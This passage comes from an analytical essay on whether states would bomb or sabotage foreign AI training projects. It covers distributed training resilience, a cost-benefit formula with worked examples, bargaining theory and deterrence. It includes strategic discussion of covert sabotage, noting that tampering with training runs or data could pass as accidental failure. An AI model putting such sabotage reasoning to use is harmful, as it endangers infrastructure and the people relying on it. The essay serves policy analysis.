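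A large company can lay its own fibre instead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run split between 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre network. Each step would take about five seconds of computing. Exchanging the results would take less than a quarter of a second, adding at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

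The 23-site design exists only on paper and is meant to find enough electricity. All the sites would work in sync, so losing one would halt the run until engineers disconnected it. The remaining sites would still have between 92 and 97 per cent of the power. An attacker would have to destroy many sites to do more than interrupt the run.

Companies have split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained at many sites. It also warns that such training will be harder for governments to detect or shut down. In June 2026, however, Epoch still described clusters of several campuses as uncommon, and said they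 had been demonstrated only below the scale of the largest runs. It had predicted in late 2025 that single-site training would probably remain the norm for two years.

Google DeepMind has gone further towards training that can survive the loss of a site. In its Decoupled DiLoCo method, groups of chips called learners each train their own copy of the model and periodically send updates to a central program. The program combines the updates once a minimum number of learners have sent them, so the run continues without any that have failed. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly supply. In tests with deliberate faults, training continued after whole learners dropped out, and they rejoined when they recovered. Models trained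 this way averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 for the usual method.

The results at large scale come from simulation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) modelled 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips split into 16 separate groups, or learners, the system spent 86 per cent of its time on useful work, against 40 per cent for a single group that could keep running without its failed chips. But the simulated failures were random and temporary, whereas a bombed site would be gone for the rest of the run. The model trained across four regions also had less than a fiftieth of the parameters of DeepSeek-V3. The method makes it plausible that a leading project could survive the loss of a site, but nobody has shown this at full scale.

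The most dispersed option is to pool thousands of machines over the internet, which would leave an attacker almost nothing to aim at. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade because volunteers could not gather enough chips. Spreading the work also wastes some computing. In tests of an earlier version of DiLoCo, using eight groups of machines instead of one lowered performance as much as cutting the computing by a third.

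*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a larger training run over the internet, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model whose results approach those of centrally trained models of similar size. The comparison models include Meta's LLaMA-2 family, from 2023, so this is far behind the frontier. A government that lost all its big data centres could not keep up with leading AI projects by training over the internet instead.

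Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than other stages of training. The model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, and machines in different places can generate the attempts with little communication. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, losing one site will disrupt a project less.

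### Finding the right site

An attacker often cannot tell who is using a large data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so an attack meant for one of them would also hit the others, and much of the target's work would continue in other companies' data centres. A project can also rent hardware in other countries, and the attacker would then have to bomb a country it had no quarrel with.

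Even if an attacker identifies the right building, the computers inside may not be running the work the attacker wants to stop. A site can run many unrelated tasks at once, and Epoch has estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An important discovery could come from a small experiment at a site nobody was watching. The attacker would need a source inside the project to know which run mattered.

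This uncertainty is central to Wildeford and Delaney's case against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They doubt that a rival could judge how capable a system was, even if the developer worked in the open. They also argue that an attacker could not count on success, because developers could move their training, rebuild, or put data centres underground. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that threats of sabotage can hold back AI development only while projects are easy to observe and disrupt. It says both conditions probably hold while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

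### Too early or too late

A government that attacks early has little to destroy. A site under construction may not hold any chips yet, and the developer can send them elsewhere. The evidence is also weakest at this stage, since a half-built data centre looks much the same whether it will train a dangerous system or answer customers' questions. The attacker would be asking its allies and its own public to accept a bombing because of what the building might be used for two years later.

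By the time the evidence is strong, an attack may have little left to prevent. Convincing evidence would probably be a finished model doing something alarming, and by then the developer could have copied the weights to other sites or countries. An attack during the training run, perhaps a hundred days long, could do real damage, since the chips would be in place and the model incomplete. But the attacker would have to know that this was the run to stop, and the developer would have to have kept its checkpoints in one place. Storing a copy elsewhere every night is inexpensive, and in the example of Colossus 2 it cuts the delay caused by an attack from 125 days to nine.

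A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, apparently from one of the people who proposed MAIM, argues that there is a later opportunity to intervene. It places the danger at the stage when thousands of AI systems take over the research and start improving their successors, which would probably take months and which other states could notice and disrupt. The argument has some force because research on that scale needs enormous numbers of chips, which copied weights can't replace. But a laboratory may hand its research over to AI one task at a time, with no outward sign of when people stopped doing most of it. A rival waiting for that stage to begin could easily miss it or mistake ordinary work for it.

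## When does destroying a project cost less than letting it continue?

A government that cannot tell a dangerous AI system from ordinary work still has to decide whether to attack. It has to weigh the harm it expects from the project against the harm it expects to suffer for attacking. In the simplest version of that comparison, destroying the project beats tolerating it if

p × q × L > c + d × R

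where:

- p is the chance that the project succeeds, meaning that it gives the host the capability the attacker fears
- q is the share of that risk that the attack removes
- L is the loss to the attacker if the project succeeds
- c is the direct cost of the attack, including any diplomatic damage that follows whether or not the host hits back
- d is the chance that the host retaliates
- R is the damage that retaliation does to the attacker

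The left side is the expected loss that an attack prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of the attack.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose the attacker would lose 100 if the project succeeded, and the project has a 30 per cent chance of success. An open attack would halve the risk, at a loss of 3 to the attacker. A weak host has a 20 per cent chance of retaliating and could do damage of 10. A strong host has a 30 per cent chance of retaliating and could do damage of 200, twice the loss from the project's success.

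The attacker could also covertly sabotage the strong host's project. This would cost 1 and remove a fifth of the risk, with a 2 per cent chance that the host identifies the attacker and retaliates. Alternatively, the attacker could try to acquire the project by theft or conquest. Theft costs 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of gaining a capability worth 10, but it leaves the host's project intact. Conquering the weak host costs 25 in total and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, the attacker gains the capability and removes the whole expected loss of 30.

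| Option | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack on the weak host | 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 | 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 | +10 |
| Open attack on the strong host | 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 | 3 + 0.3 × 200 = 63 | −48 |
| Covert sabotage of the strong host | 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 | 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 5 | +1 |
| Theft | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Conquest of the weak host | 0.5 × (10 + 30) = 20 | 25 | −5 |

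The attacker expects to lose much less by attacking the weak host than by letting the project continue. The expected losses would be equal if the project had a 10 per cent chance of success, so a government following the formula would bomb projects that would most likely have failed anyway.

In this example, an open attack on the strong host is always worse than letting the project continue. Even if the project were certain to succeed, the attack would prevent a loss of only 50 while causing a loss of 63. If the project has a 30 per cent chance of success, any chance of retaliation above 6 per cent is enough to protect the strong host, so it doesn't have to make retaliation certain, or even likely.

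Sabotaging the strong host is still barely worthwhile, and would stop being so if the chance of retaliation rose above 2.5 per cent. But a host that discovered sabotage might well retaliate less than fully, which would make sabotage more attractive than the table suggests. Against the weak host, the same sabotage would net 4.8, less than half as much as open attack. A strong deterrent therefore leads a calculating attacker to choose sabotage over bombing, but still leaves the host in some danger, as Bostrom implied with the word "especially".

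The value of q matters as much as the deterrent. If an attack on the weak host removed less than a sixth of the risk, it would not be worth its cost of 5. A strike that delays a company with many data centres by six weeks may well remove less than that, because a delay only reduces the risk if the attacker uses the time, for instance to catch up or negotiate. A strike could also increase the risk if it led the host to turn a commercial project into a military one.

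### Taking and destroying in the same example

If the attacker can choose only one option against the weak host, it should destroy the project. But it could steal the weights first and then bomb the project, which would be worth 15 if the theft did not reduce its fear of the project.

Theft would probably reduce that fear somewhat, because a government with its own copy of a model has less to lose from the host having one. If the copy halved the loss to 50, the later attack would have a net benefit of only 2.5, and if it cut the loss by more than two thirds, the attack would leave the attacker worse off. Bostrom's assumption that a state would destroy a project "instead" of acquiring it therefore holds when a copy removes most of the danger, but not when the host can use its larger stock of chips to pull ahead again.

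Conquest looks like a poor option in this example mainly because of its cost. It would produce a net gain if it cost less than 20, or if the invader had more than a 62.5 per cent chance of capturing the project intact. Against the strong host, theft has a higher net payoff than sabotage, but the example leaves out the chance that a strong host would also retaliate for theft.

### Why the two states might not make a deal

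An attack can benefit the attacker and still be wasteful. Suppose the attack on the weak host is worth 10 to the attacker, but the host would lose 40 in chips, buildings and business. If the host instead gave the attacker something worth 20, perhaps money or access to the model, both would be better off than after an attack.

The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why rational states fight when a deal would leave both better off. In his example, two states are dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better under any split that gives each at least $31. An explanation of why war happens therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't agree on a split, as well as how one of them benefits from fighting.

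He accepted that some disputes might have no middle position, but found this unconvincing as a general explanation, because states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. He thought two other obstacles mattered more.

One is private information. If both states are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Sharing information may not resolve this, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Sometimes a state cannot even prove a strength it really has. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Russia underestimated Japan's forces. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed to be stronger, and Japan would have hurt its chances by revealing how it planned to win.

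A host country that wanted to reassure a rival about its AI project would face a similar problem. To prove that its system was far from a takeoff, it might have to let the rival's experts into the laboratory, where they would also learn what to steal and which buildings to attack.

The other obstacle is the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself not to use power it will have later. The host might sincerely promise to share the benefits of its AI and leave its neighbours alone. But once it is far stronger, nobody could make it keep that promise, and the rival can foresee this before the project is finished.

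Fearon stressed that a declining state might attack even if it never expected an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the other side was stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but such a promise would have been so hard to enforce that it was hardly worth making. Fearon did not claim that this fear alone caused the First World War, only that it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

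### How large a shift of power has to be

Most changes in relative power do not lead to war, but a large enough change can leave the two sides with no credible deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that bargaining breaks down when the shift of power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year, so fighting now is worth 60 per cent of the remaining 80, or 48 a year. Next year its chance will fall to 30 per cent. The rising state could then expect 56 a year from war and would accept no less in peace, which leaves the declining state 44 at most. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it will fight now for 48. If its chance fell only to 40 per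 cent, it could keep 52 in peace and would have no reason to fight. With these figures, it has a reason to fight only if its chance will fall by more than 25 percentage points.

A gradual shift in power gives the declining state less reason to attack, because it gets years of good terms before the bad ones arrive, and most governments care less about a distant loss. A fast takeoff would be about as large and sudden a shift as anyone has imagined. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that both of Fearon's obstacles to a peaceful bargain, especially the commitment problem, contribute to a significant risk of war as one state nears superintelligence.

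In the basic versions of Fearon's and Powell's models, though, the winner of the war gets everything from then on, so the loser's future power no longer matters. A raid on a data centre removes the commitment problem only for as long as the damage lasts, because the host can rebuild. Within a year or two, the attacker may face the same rising power, now with a new grievance.

A rising state can avoid an attack by giving its rivals part of the source of its new strength, if it can transfer that part reliably. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon read the practice as this kind of transfer. Model weights are much easier to hand over than a province, because the owner keeps its own copy. But the host would also have to share later models, or the chips to build them.

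### When the rival cannot see the programme clearly

Power can shift because one country's economy grows faster, or because its government decides to build something. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a rival can try to deter by threatening to attack. In their model, if the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat is enough to prevent it and there is peace. If the rival cannot, the investing state may try to finish in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

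An AI project falls between these cases, since a rival can see the data centre but not how good the model is. Hosts also have commercial reasons to build data centres, so a threat that would stop a secret weapons programme might not stop a profitable industry.

In the worked example, the attacker needs only a 10 per cent chance that the weak host's project will succeed. If the attacker's weapons improved enough to remove the whole risk, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. Better weapons would lead a calculating government to attack on weaker evidence, and more of its targets would be projects that would have failed anyway.

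A rival can also watch a project before deciding whether to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state working on nuclear weapons while another imperfectly observes its progress. Without an agreement to stop the programme, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. The observer sometimes finds out too late, and it may sometimes attack because it wrongly believes the programme has advanced.

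That leaves time for a deal, but apparently not at every stage. Bas and Coe argued that a deal over a nuclear programme is most likely when the programme is still rudimentary or seems close to success. The late deal has to offer the state more, and it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects this better offer will refuse the early one and keep working. An AI developer could refuse an early agreement for the same reason, but it would be taking a bigger risk, because a rival might not recognise the late stage in time to make an offer.

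Better intelligence, sabotage and the ability to launch preventive attacks may discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons but encourage others, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, which summarises the 2016 model.

### Closing windows

Waiting is dangerous for the attacker if the project will give the host a deterrent. For instance, a weak host might use its AI to build better air defences or cyberweapons. If the attacker thinks it can strike safely this year but not next year, it has a reason to strike before it knows whether the project is a threat.

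The worked example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose that in a year the attacker will know for certain whether the project will succeed, and that the host will still be weak. The attacker can then leave a failing project alone and save the cost of a pointless attack. In the 30 per cent of cases where the project will succeed, an attack will prevent a loss of 50 at a cost of 5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5, more than the 10 from attacking now.

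Now suppose that by next year the project will have turned the weak host into the strong one. An open attack would then no longer be worthwhile, even if the project were certain to succeed. Sabotage would still be worth 15 in those cases, or 4.5 on average. Attacking now is worth 10, so it is better than waiting.

The attacker doesn't know which of these futures it faces. With these numbers, it should strike now if it thinks the host has more than about a 39 per cent chance of gaining the strong deterrent within the year. If the attacker has no means of sabotage, the threshold falls to about 26 per cent.

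The opportunity to attack can also pass without any new deterrent if the project becomes harder to destroy. If copies of the weights had spread to other sites by next year and an attack then removed only 35 per cent of the risk, waiting would be worth 9 and striking now would be the better choice.

The chance to attack a nuclear weapons program ends at a fairly clear point, when the state acquires the weapons. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, the rival then offers a settlement that the state accepts, and no war occurs. An AI project might have no such dividing line. The host might gain a capability that protects it without anyone outside noticing, or the rival might imagine one that didn't exist. A nervous government could easily persuade itself that it had one last chance to attack.

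The argument applies most clearly to a host that is weak now and expects to be strong soon. It is less persuasive against a host that already has nuclear weapons. That host's project might strengthen its deterrent, but the time for a low-risk open attack has already passed.

A host that understands this might hide its progress until it is safe from attack, which would make its rival more suspicious. It might instead slow down. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) modelled a similar problem, in which a state is about to become stronger by gaining an ally. The allies can limit the power of their alliance, or how quickly they put it into effect, to avoid provoking their common enemy. Preventive war is still possible in the model, but the conditions that make it most attractive also make it unlikely to happen.

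The host could also strike first if it expected an attack. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would also like to shoot the other in the back. If striking first improves a state's chances enough, neither side can trust the other to keep any agreement. He doubted that a first-strike advantage had ever been enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about this advantage, he found no sign that they reasoned this way, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then.

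### Where the comparison is weakest

Leaders are bad at judging probabilities such as p, and are often more certain of their estimates than the evidence allows. Schub argued in *Are You Certain?* that this unwarranted certainty can make war more likely. He found it most common when the officials who run the country's diplomacy are not involved in making the estimate, and when leaders have no combat experience. A secret assessment of a foreign AI project by a few technical specialists could easily leave those officials out.

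False precision about the project's chance of success would not change whether attacking today is better than letting the project continue. A leader who is certain that the chance is 30 per cent would reach the same answer as one who thinks it could be anywhere between zero and 60 per cent, with an average of 30. But false precision does affect the decision to wait, because a leader who thinks there is nothing left to learn will see no point in watching for another year.

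L is even harder to estimate, because no country has ever lost a race to superintelligence. In the example, the attacker thinks retaliation by the strong host would be twice as bad as the project's success. If it thought the two were equally bad, at 200 each, the attack would prevent a loss of 30 but cause a loss of 63. If it put the loss from the project's success above 420, a little over twice the damage from retaliation, it would attack despite the deterrent. A government that feared permanent subjugation or extinction might conceivably put the loss that high. The scholarly dispute over whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance is largely about the size of L.

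If L were below about 33, the attacker would expect to lose more by bombing even a weak host than by letting the project continue. The project might even benefit its neighbours through trade, cheaper medicine or access to the model, in which case they would have no reason to attack it.

The formula also treats a country as one person with one set of interests. Powell showed how a ruling faction might choose war over a settlement that was better for the country, because victory would improve its chances of staying in power. An unpopular government might order a strike on a foreign data centre for that reason, or hold back because its own companies rented computers there. Fearon deliberately left domestic politics and irrational leaders out of his theory, but thought both mattered in practice.

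Reputation can change the calculation for both sides. An attacker might accept a loss on one strike to discourage other countries from starting similar projects. A weak host might retaliate even when it was sure to come off worse, to deter others from attacking it. Fearon thought that small nations sometimes fight losing wars against large ones for this reason. In the worked example, however, the weak host would have to be able to do more damage to deter an attack. Even if it were certain to retaliate, it could do damage of only 10, so the attacker would lose 13 by striking and avoid a loss of 15.

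The formula is therefore more useful for comparing hosts than for predicting an attack on any one of them. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Finally, the formula assumes that tolerating a project costs nothing unless it succeeds, but the rival may have to spend heavily on its own AI, defences and spies for as long as the project continues. Powell pointed out that a state might go to war to escape such a burden even if it could deter its opponent indefinitely. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead forever might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government", and that it might have to consider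 starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, and kept paying for deterrence until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

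## What deters an attack on a host country?

The strong host in the worked example was safe from open attack because it had a 30 per cent chance of retaliating and could do damage of 200. The attacker's expected loss was therefore 60, and anything above 12 would have been enough to deter it. A real government has to guess both numbers, and with most deterrents one is high and the other is low. Nuclear weapons could do almost unlimited damage, but few people would believe a threat to use them in response to an attack on a data centre. A threat to cut off trade is easy to believe but does much less harm.

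### The host's own nuclear weapons

A nuclear arsenal deters a first strike only if enough of it would survive to hit back. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think the American arsenal might survive even an attacker with very advanced AI, partly because submarines are hard to find in deep water. But an attacker that only wanted to destroy a data centre would not attack the arsenal, and would be betting that the host would not use it in response.

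An attacker has some reason to bet that a nuclear-armed host would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib argue that a nuclear threat is credible only when the stakes are high enough to justify the risk of a counterstrike. The United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear weapons over the invasion of Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake there.

States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to hit nuclear-capable Russian bombers. None of the attacked states responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and a government at peace has much more to lose by attacking a nuclear-armed state.

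Nuclear weapons still protect a data centre to some extent, because the attacker can't be sure that the fighting would stop after one exchange. In the worked example, a 6 per cent chance of very heavy retaliation was enough to deter an open attack. Most nuclear-armed hosts could also retaliate with conventional bombers and missiles, a threat that is much easier to believe than a nuclear one.

The attacker's motive also makes the host's threat to retaliate more credible. A government would bomb a foreign AI project because it thought the project could decide which country dominates the world. If the host agrees, it will see its data centres as a vital interest and may take risks for them that it would not take for a steelworks.

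### Conventional missiles

A host without nuclear weapons can threaten the attacker's cities or industry with conventional missiles. South Korea has a plan, announced in 2016, to answer a North Korean nuclear attack with conventional missile strikes on the North's leadership. The threat is credible because South Korea could carry it out without anyone's permission and without being the first to use nuclear weapons.

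The missiles need the range to reach something valuable, and enough of them have to survive the first attack and get past the enemy's defences. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in twelve days. Israeli and American defences stopped most of them, and the rest killed about 30 people. Israel evidently considered these losses acceptable, since it went to war with Iran again eight months later.

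Attacks on industry can do more damage with fewer weapons. In September 2019 a single drone and cruise missile attack on two Saudi oil sites briefly cut the country's oil output by about half. A host could similarly threaten the attacker's own data centres, refineries or power stations. A threat to destroy one of the attacker's data centres in return for the loss of its own is easy to believe because it is proportionate, but it does little to deter an attacker that has few data centres or is out of range. A small Gulf state might be able to hit Iran this way, but not the United States or China.

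### An ally's guarantee

A weak host can ask a stronger state to retaliate on its behalf, but the stronger state might not do so. NATO's treaty obliges each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which could mean war or much less. In 1961 the French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would be ready to trade New York for Paris. France built its own nuclear weapons partly because de Gaulle did not believe the United States would.

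The threat of retaliation can deter an attacker who doubts it will be carried out. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, reckoned that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Soviet Union, but that it took a 95 per cent chance to reassure the Europeans. His 5 per cent is close to the 6 per cent in the worked example, but both figures depend on the assumption that the ally's response would be devastating.

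For a data centre, the ally might well choose something milder, and the chance of retaliation then has to be much higher:

| What the ally might do | Damage to the attacker | Chance needed to deter an open attack |
|---|---|---|
| Go to war | 200 | Above 6 per cent |
| Carry out a round of air strikes | 30 | Above 40 per cent |
| Impose sanctions | 10 | Even certainty is not enough |

The 2019 attack in Saudi Arabia tested an informal guarantee of this kind. The United States had protected the kingdom for decades, largely because of its oil. American officials blamed Iran, which denied it, and the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility. President Trump said the attack was on Saudi Arabia, not the United States. He sent troops and air defences and added sanctions, but did not bomb Iran. If the United States would not go to war over half of Saudi oil output, a guarantor probably would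 not go to war over a data centre, at least if it can get its computing elsewhere.

A guarantor may care more about a site that runs AI from its own country, but it would still have less reason to fight than the host. OpenAI, for instance, could lose Stargate UAE and keep most of its computing capacity.

The ally can make its promise more credible by saying in advance exactly what the promise covers. The United States has repeatedly declared that its treaty with Japan applies to the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which China claims. The islands are worth very little in themselves, but after that declaration, an American president who did nothing if they were attacked would alarm every other ally. A president could make the same declaration about a data centre. That would make breaking the promise more damaging, but it would also make a war over the data centre more likely.

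### Foreign troops and companies on the site

Stationing troops in a host country makes an ally's guarantee to defend it harder to abandon. During the Cold War, the Western garrison in West Berlin was far too small to hold the city. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that it still deterred the Soviet Union, because an attack would have killed Western soldiers and their governments could hardly have failed to respond.

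The protection from hosting American soldiers may not extend far beyond the soldiers themselves. Al Udeid in Qatar is the largest American base in the Middle East. In September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha, a short drive from the base, where leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas were meeting. No Americans died, and the United States did not retaliate. Three weeks later Trump signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. The thousands of American troops already in Qatar had evidently not been a sufficient guarantee.

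Foreign companies are a weaker deterrent of the same kind. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it with Nvidia chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). An attack would damage the business of all three American companies. But a data centre needs few people on site, particularly at night, so an attacker who telephoned a warning first could destroy it without killing anyone, and governments seldom go to war over property. Several data centres in the Gulf came under attack in 2026 despite the region's close ties to American technology firms.

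The nationality of the companies also matters. An American operator might restrain an attacker that wants to avoid a fight with the United States, but would attract one already in such a fight. A campus with both American and Chinese customers might be safer, since either government would damage its own companies by attacking it. But such a campus would be hard to arrange, because the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips.

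### Economic leverage

A host can threaten to withhold something the attacker needs. This works best when the attacker has no other supplier, as the United States found in 2025 when China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The restrictions helped bring about a trade truce that October. The host must also be able to bear its own losses from the embargo, and the attacker must not be able to seize or destroy what the host withholds.

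A Gulf host could retaliate by withholding oil, but oil is a slow and imprecise weapon. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973 because of its support for Israel. Oil prices roughly quadrupled, but American support continued, and most of the producers lifted the embargo the following March. A similar shock today might not hurt the AI industry much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an April 2026 assessment that even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing, though it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment.

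Taiwan has a stronger position in chips. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished part. A government that bombed a Taiwanese AI project would therefore risk its own supply. This threat is serious for the United States but less useful against China, because American export controls already keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers. But China still needs very large numbers of other chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

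A government may also lack control over an industry that looks like its own. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four on its territory. The report notes that neither kind of link establishes government control.

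The Netherlands could try to deter an attack by threatening to cut off the attacker's supply of chip-printing machines from ASML, a Dutch company. But if the attacker were the United States, it could cut off ASML's supplies too. The light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from San Diego, and the United States has used its control over such technology to press the Dutch government into restricting sales to China.

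### Why covert sabotage is harder to deter

All these threats depend on the host knowing who attacked it. A host that is bombed usually knows, but one that is sabotaged has to notice that something is wrong, work out that it was deliberate and identify the culprit. It then has to persuade its allies, perhaps without revealing how its spies found out.

Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It got into the equipment controlling the centrifuges and made them spin too fast and then too slowly, while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010).

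These centrifuges often broke on their own, though not usually in such numbers. RTÉ reports that Iranian scientists first blamed faulty equipment, poor quality control or design flaws, and took months to realize it was an attack. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, notes that when Iran publicly admitted that hostile software had affected its centrifuges, it seemed to play down the damage. A government can't easily go to war over damage that it has just told its people was minor.

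Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted it. American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of knocking American banks' websites offline between 2011 and 2013, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Many observers took this as Iran's revenge for Stuxnet, though nobody has proved it. If they were right, the retaliation came late and did far less harm than a missile attack would have.

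Accounts differ on how much the worm achieved. RTÉ calls its effect on Iran's nuclear ambitions devastating. A later assessment by Albright's institute, which Iran Times quotes, found that the attack slowed the plant's expansion but did not stop or even delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The institute's view seems more accurate, since Iran had more enriched uranium after the attack than before it.

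Secrecy probably helped limit the damage. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden can't do much more damage than could be blamed on bad luck. Fear of retaliation may therefore reduce the scale of sabotage without preventing it.

Sabotage of AI training could be mistaken for accidental failure. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Most had ordinary causes, such as faulty chips and memory. A saboteur who caused a few more might go unnoticed for weeks. One who tampered with the training data might never be discovered, because researchers are likely to blame their own design when a new model performs poorly.

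Even if a host can identify the saboteur, the punishment it threatens has to be believable, and a threat of nuclear war over ruined chips would not be. In the worked example, sabotaging the strong host was worth 5 to the attacker before any retaliation, so even a small chance of full retaliation deterred it. But to deter sabotage with only a cyberattack that does damage of 10, the host has to catch and punish more than half of all attempts.

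An ally's guarantee has the same weakness. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of mutual defence. In 2022, hackers whom Albania and the United States linked to Iran disrupted Albanian government services. Albania, a NATO member, cut diplomatic relations with Iran but did not ask its allies to invoke the promise. A host therefore has to rely more on making sabotage difficult than on threatening to retaliate.

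### Who the attacker is

A deterrent that works against one attacker may do nothing against another. An American guarantee might well deter Iran, and perhaps China, from bombing a campus in the Gulf, but it offers no protection from the United States itself. Israel's strike on Doha suggests that the guarantee may not fully deter America's friends either, since Israel could expect the United States to be angry but not to fight.

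An ally that protects a host country can also threaten it. In January 2026 Trump was demanding that Denmark, a NATO ally that relied mainly on the United States for protection against a great power, give up Greenland. For a time he would not rule out taking it by force, but he later ruled that out.

The United States, however, would rarely need to bomb an overseas data centre that runs on American technology. It can refuse export licences for new chips, or order American companies to stop operating the site. Such a host has little to deter the United States with, but these options also make an open American attack less likely. The risk of attack would grow if the host had collected enough chips to carry on alone, or seemed about to hand them to China.

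### Where the computing stands

Most countries have no leading AI data centre to attack. Only 32 host the data centres that advanced AI needs, according to Oxford University research cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the computing power in AI chips delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The American share was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, as 何 reports. India has 1.6 per cent, according to the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

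All three have nuclear weapons. The table sorts hosts by their nuclear protection. It also shows the very large campuses that companies and governments have announced outside the United States, China and Europe, as listed in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

| Type of host | Share of AI computing | Announced campuses, in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed | About 84 per cent in the United States, China and India, plus some in Britain, France and Israel | India 5 |
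| Under a nuclear guarantee, such as Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada | Part of the remaining 16 per cent | South Korea 4; Canada 3.6 |
| Neither, such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Brazil | Part of the remaining 16 per cent | UAE 5; Saudi Arabia 3.5; Brazil 2.5 |

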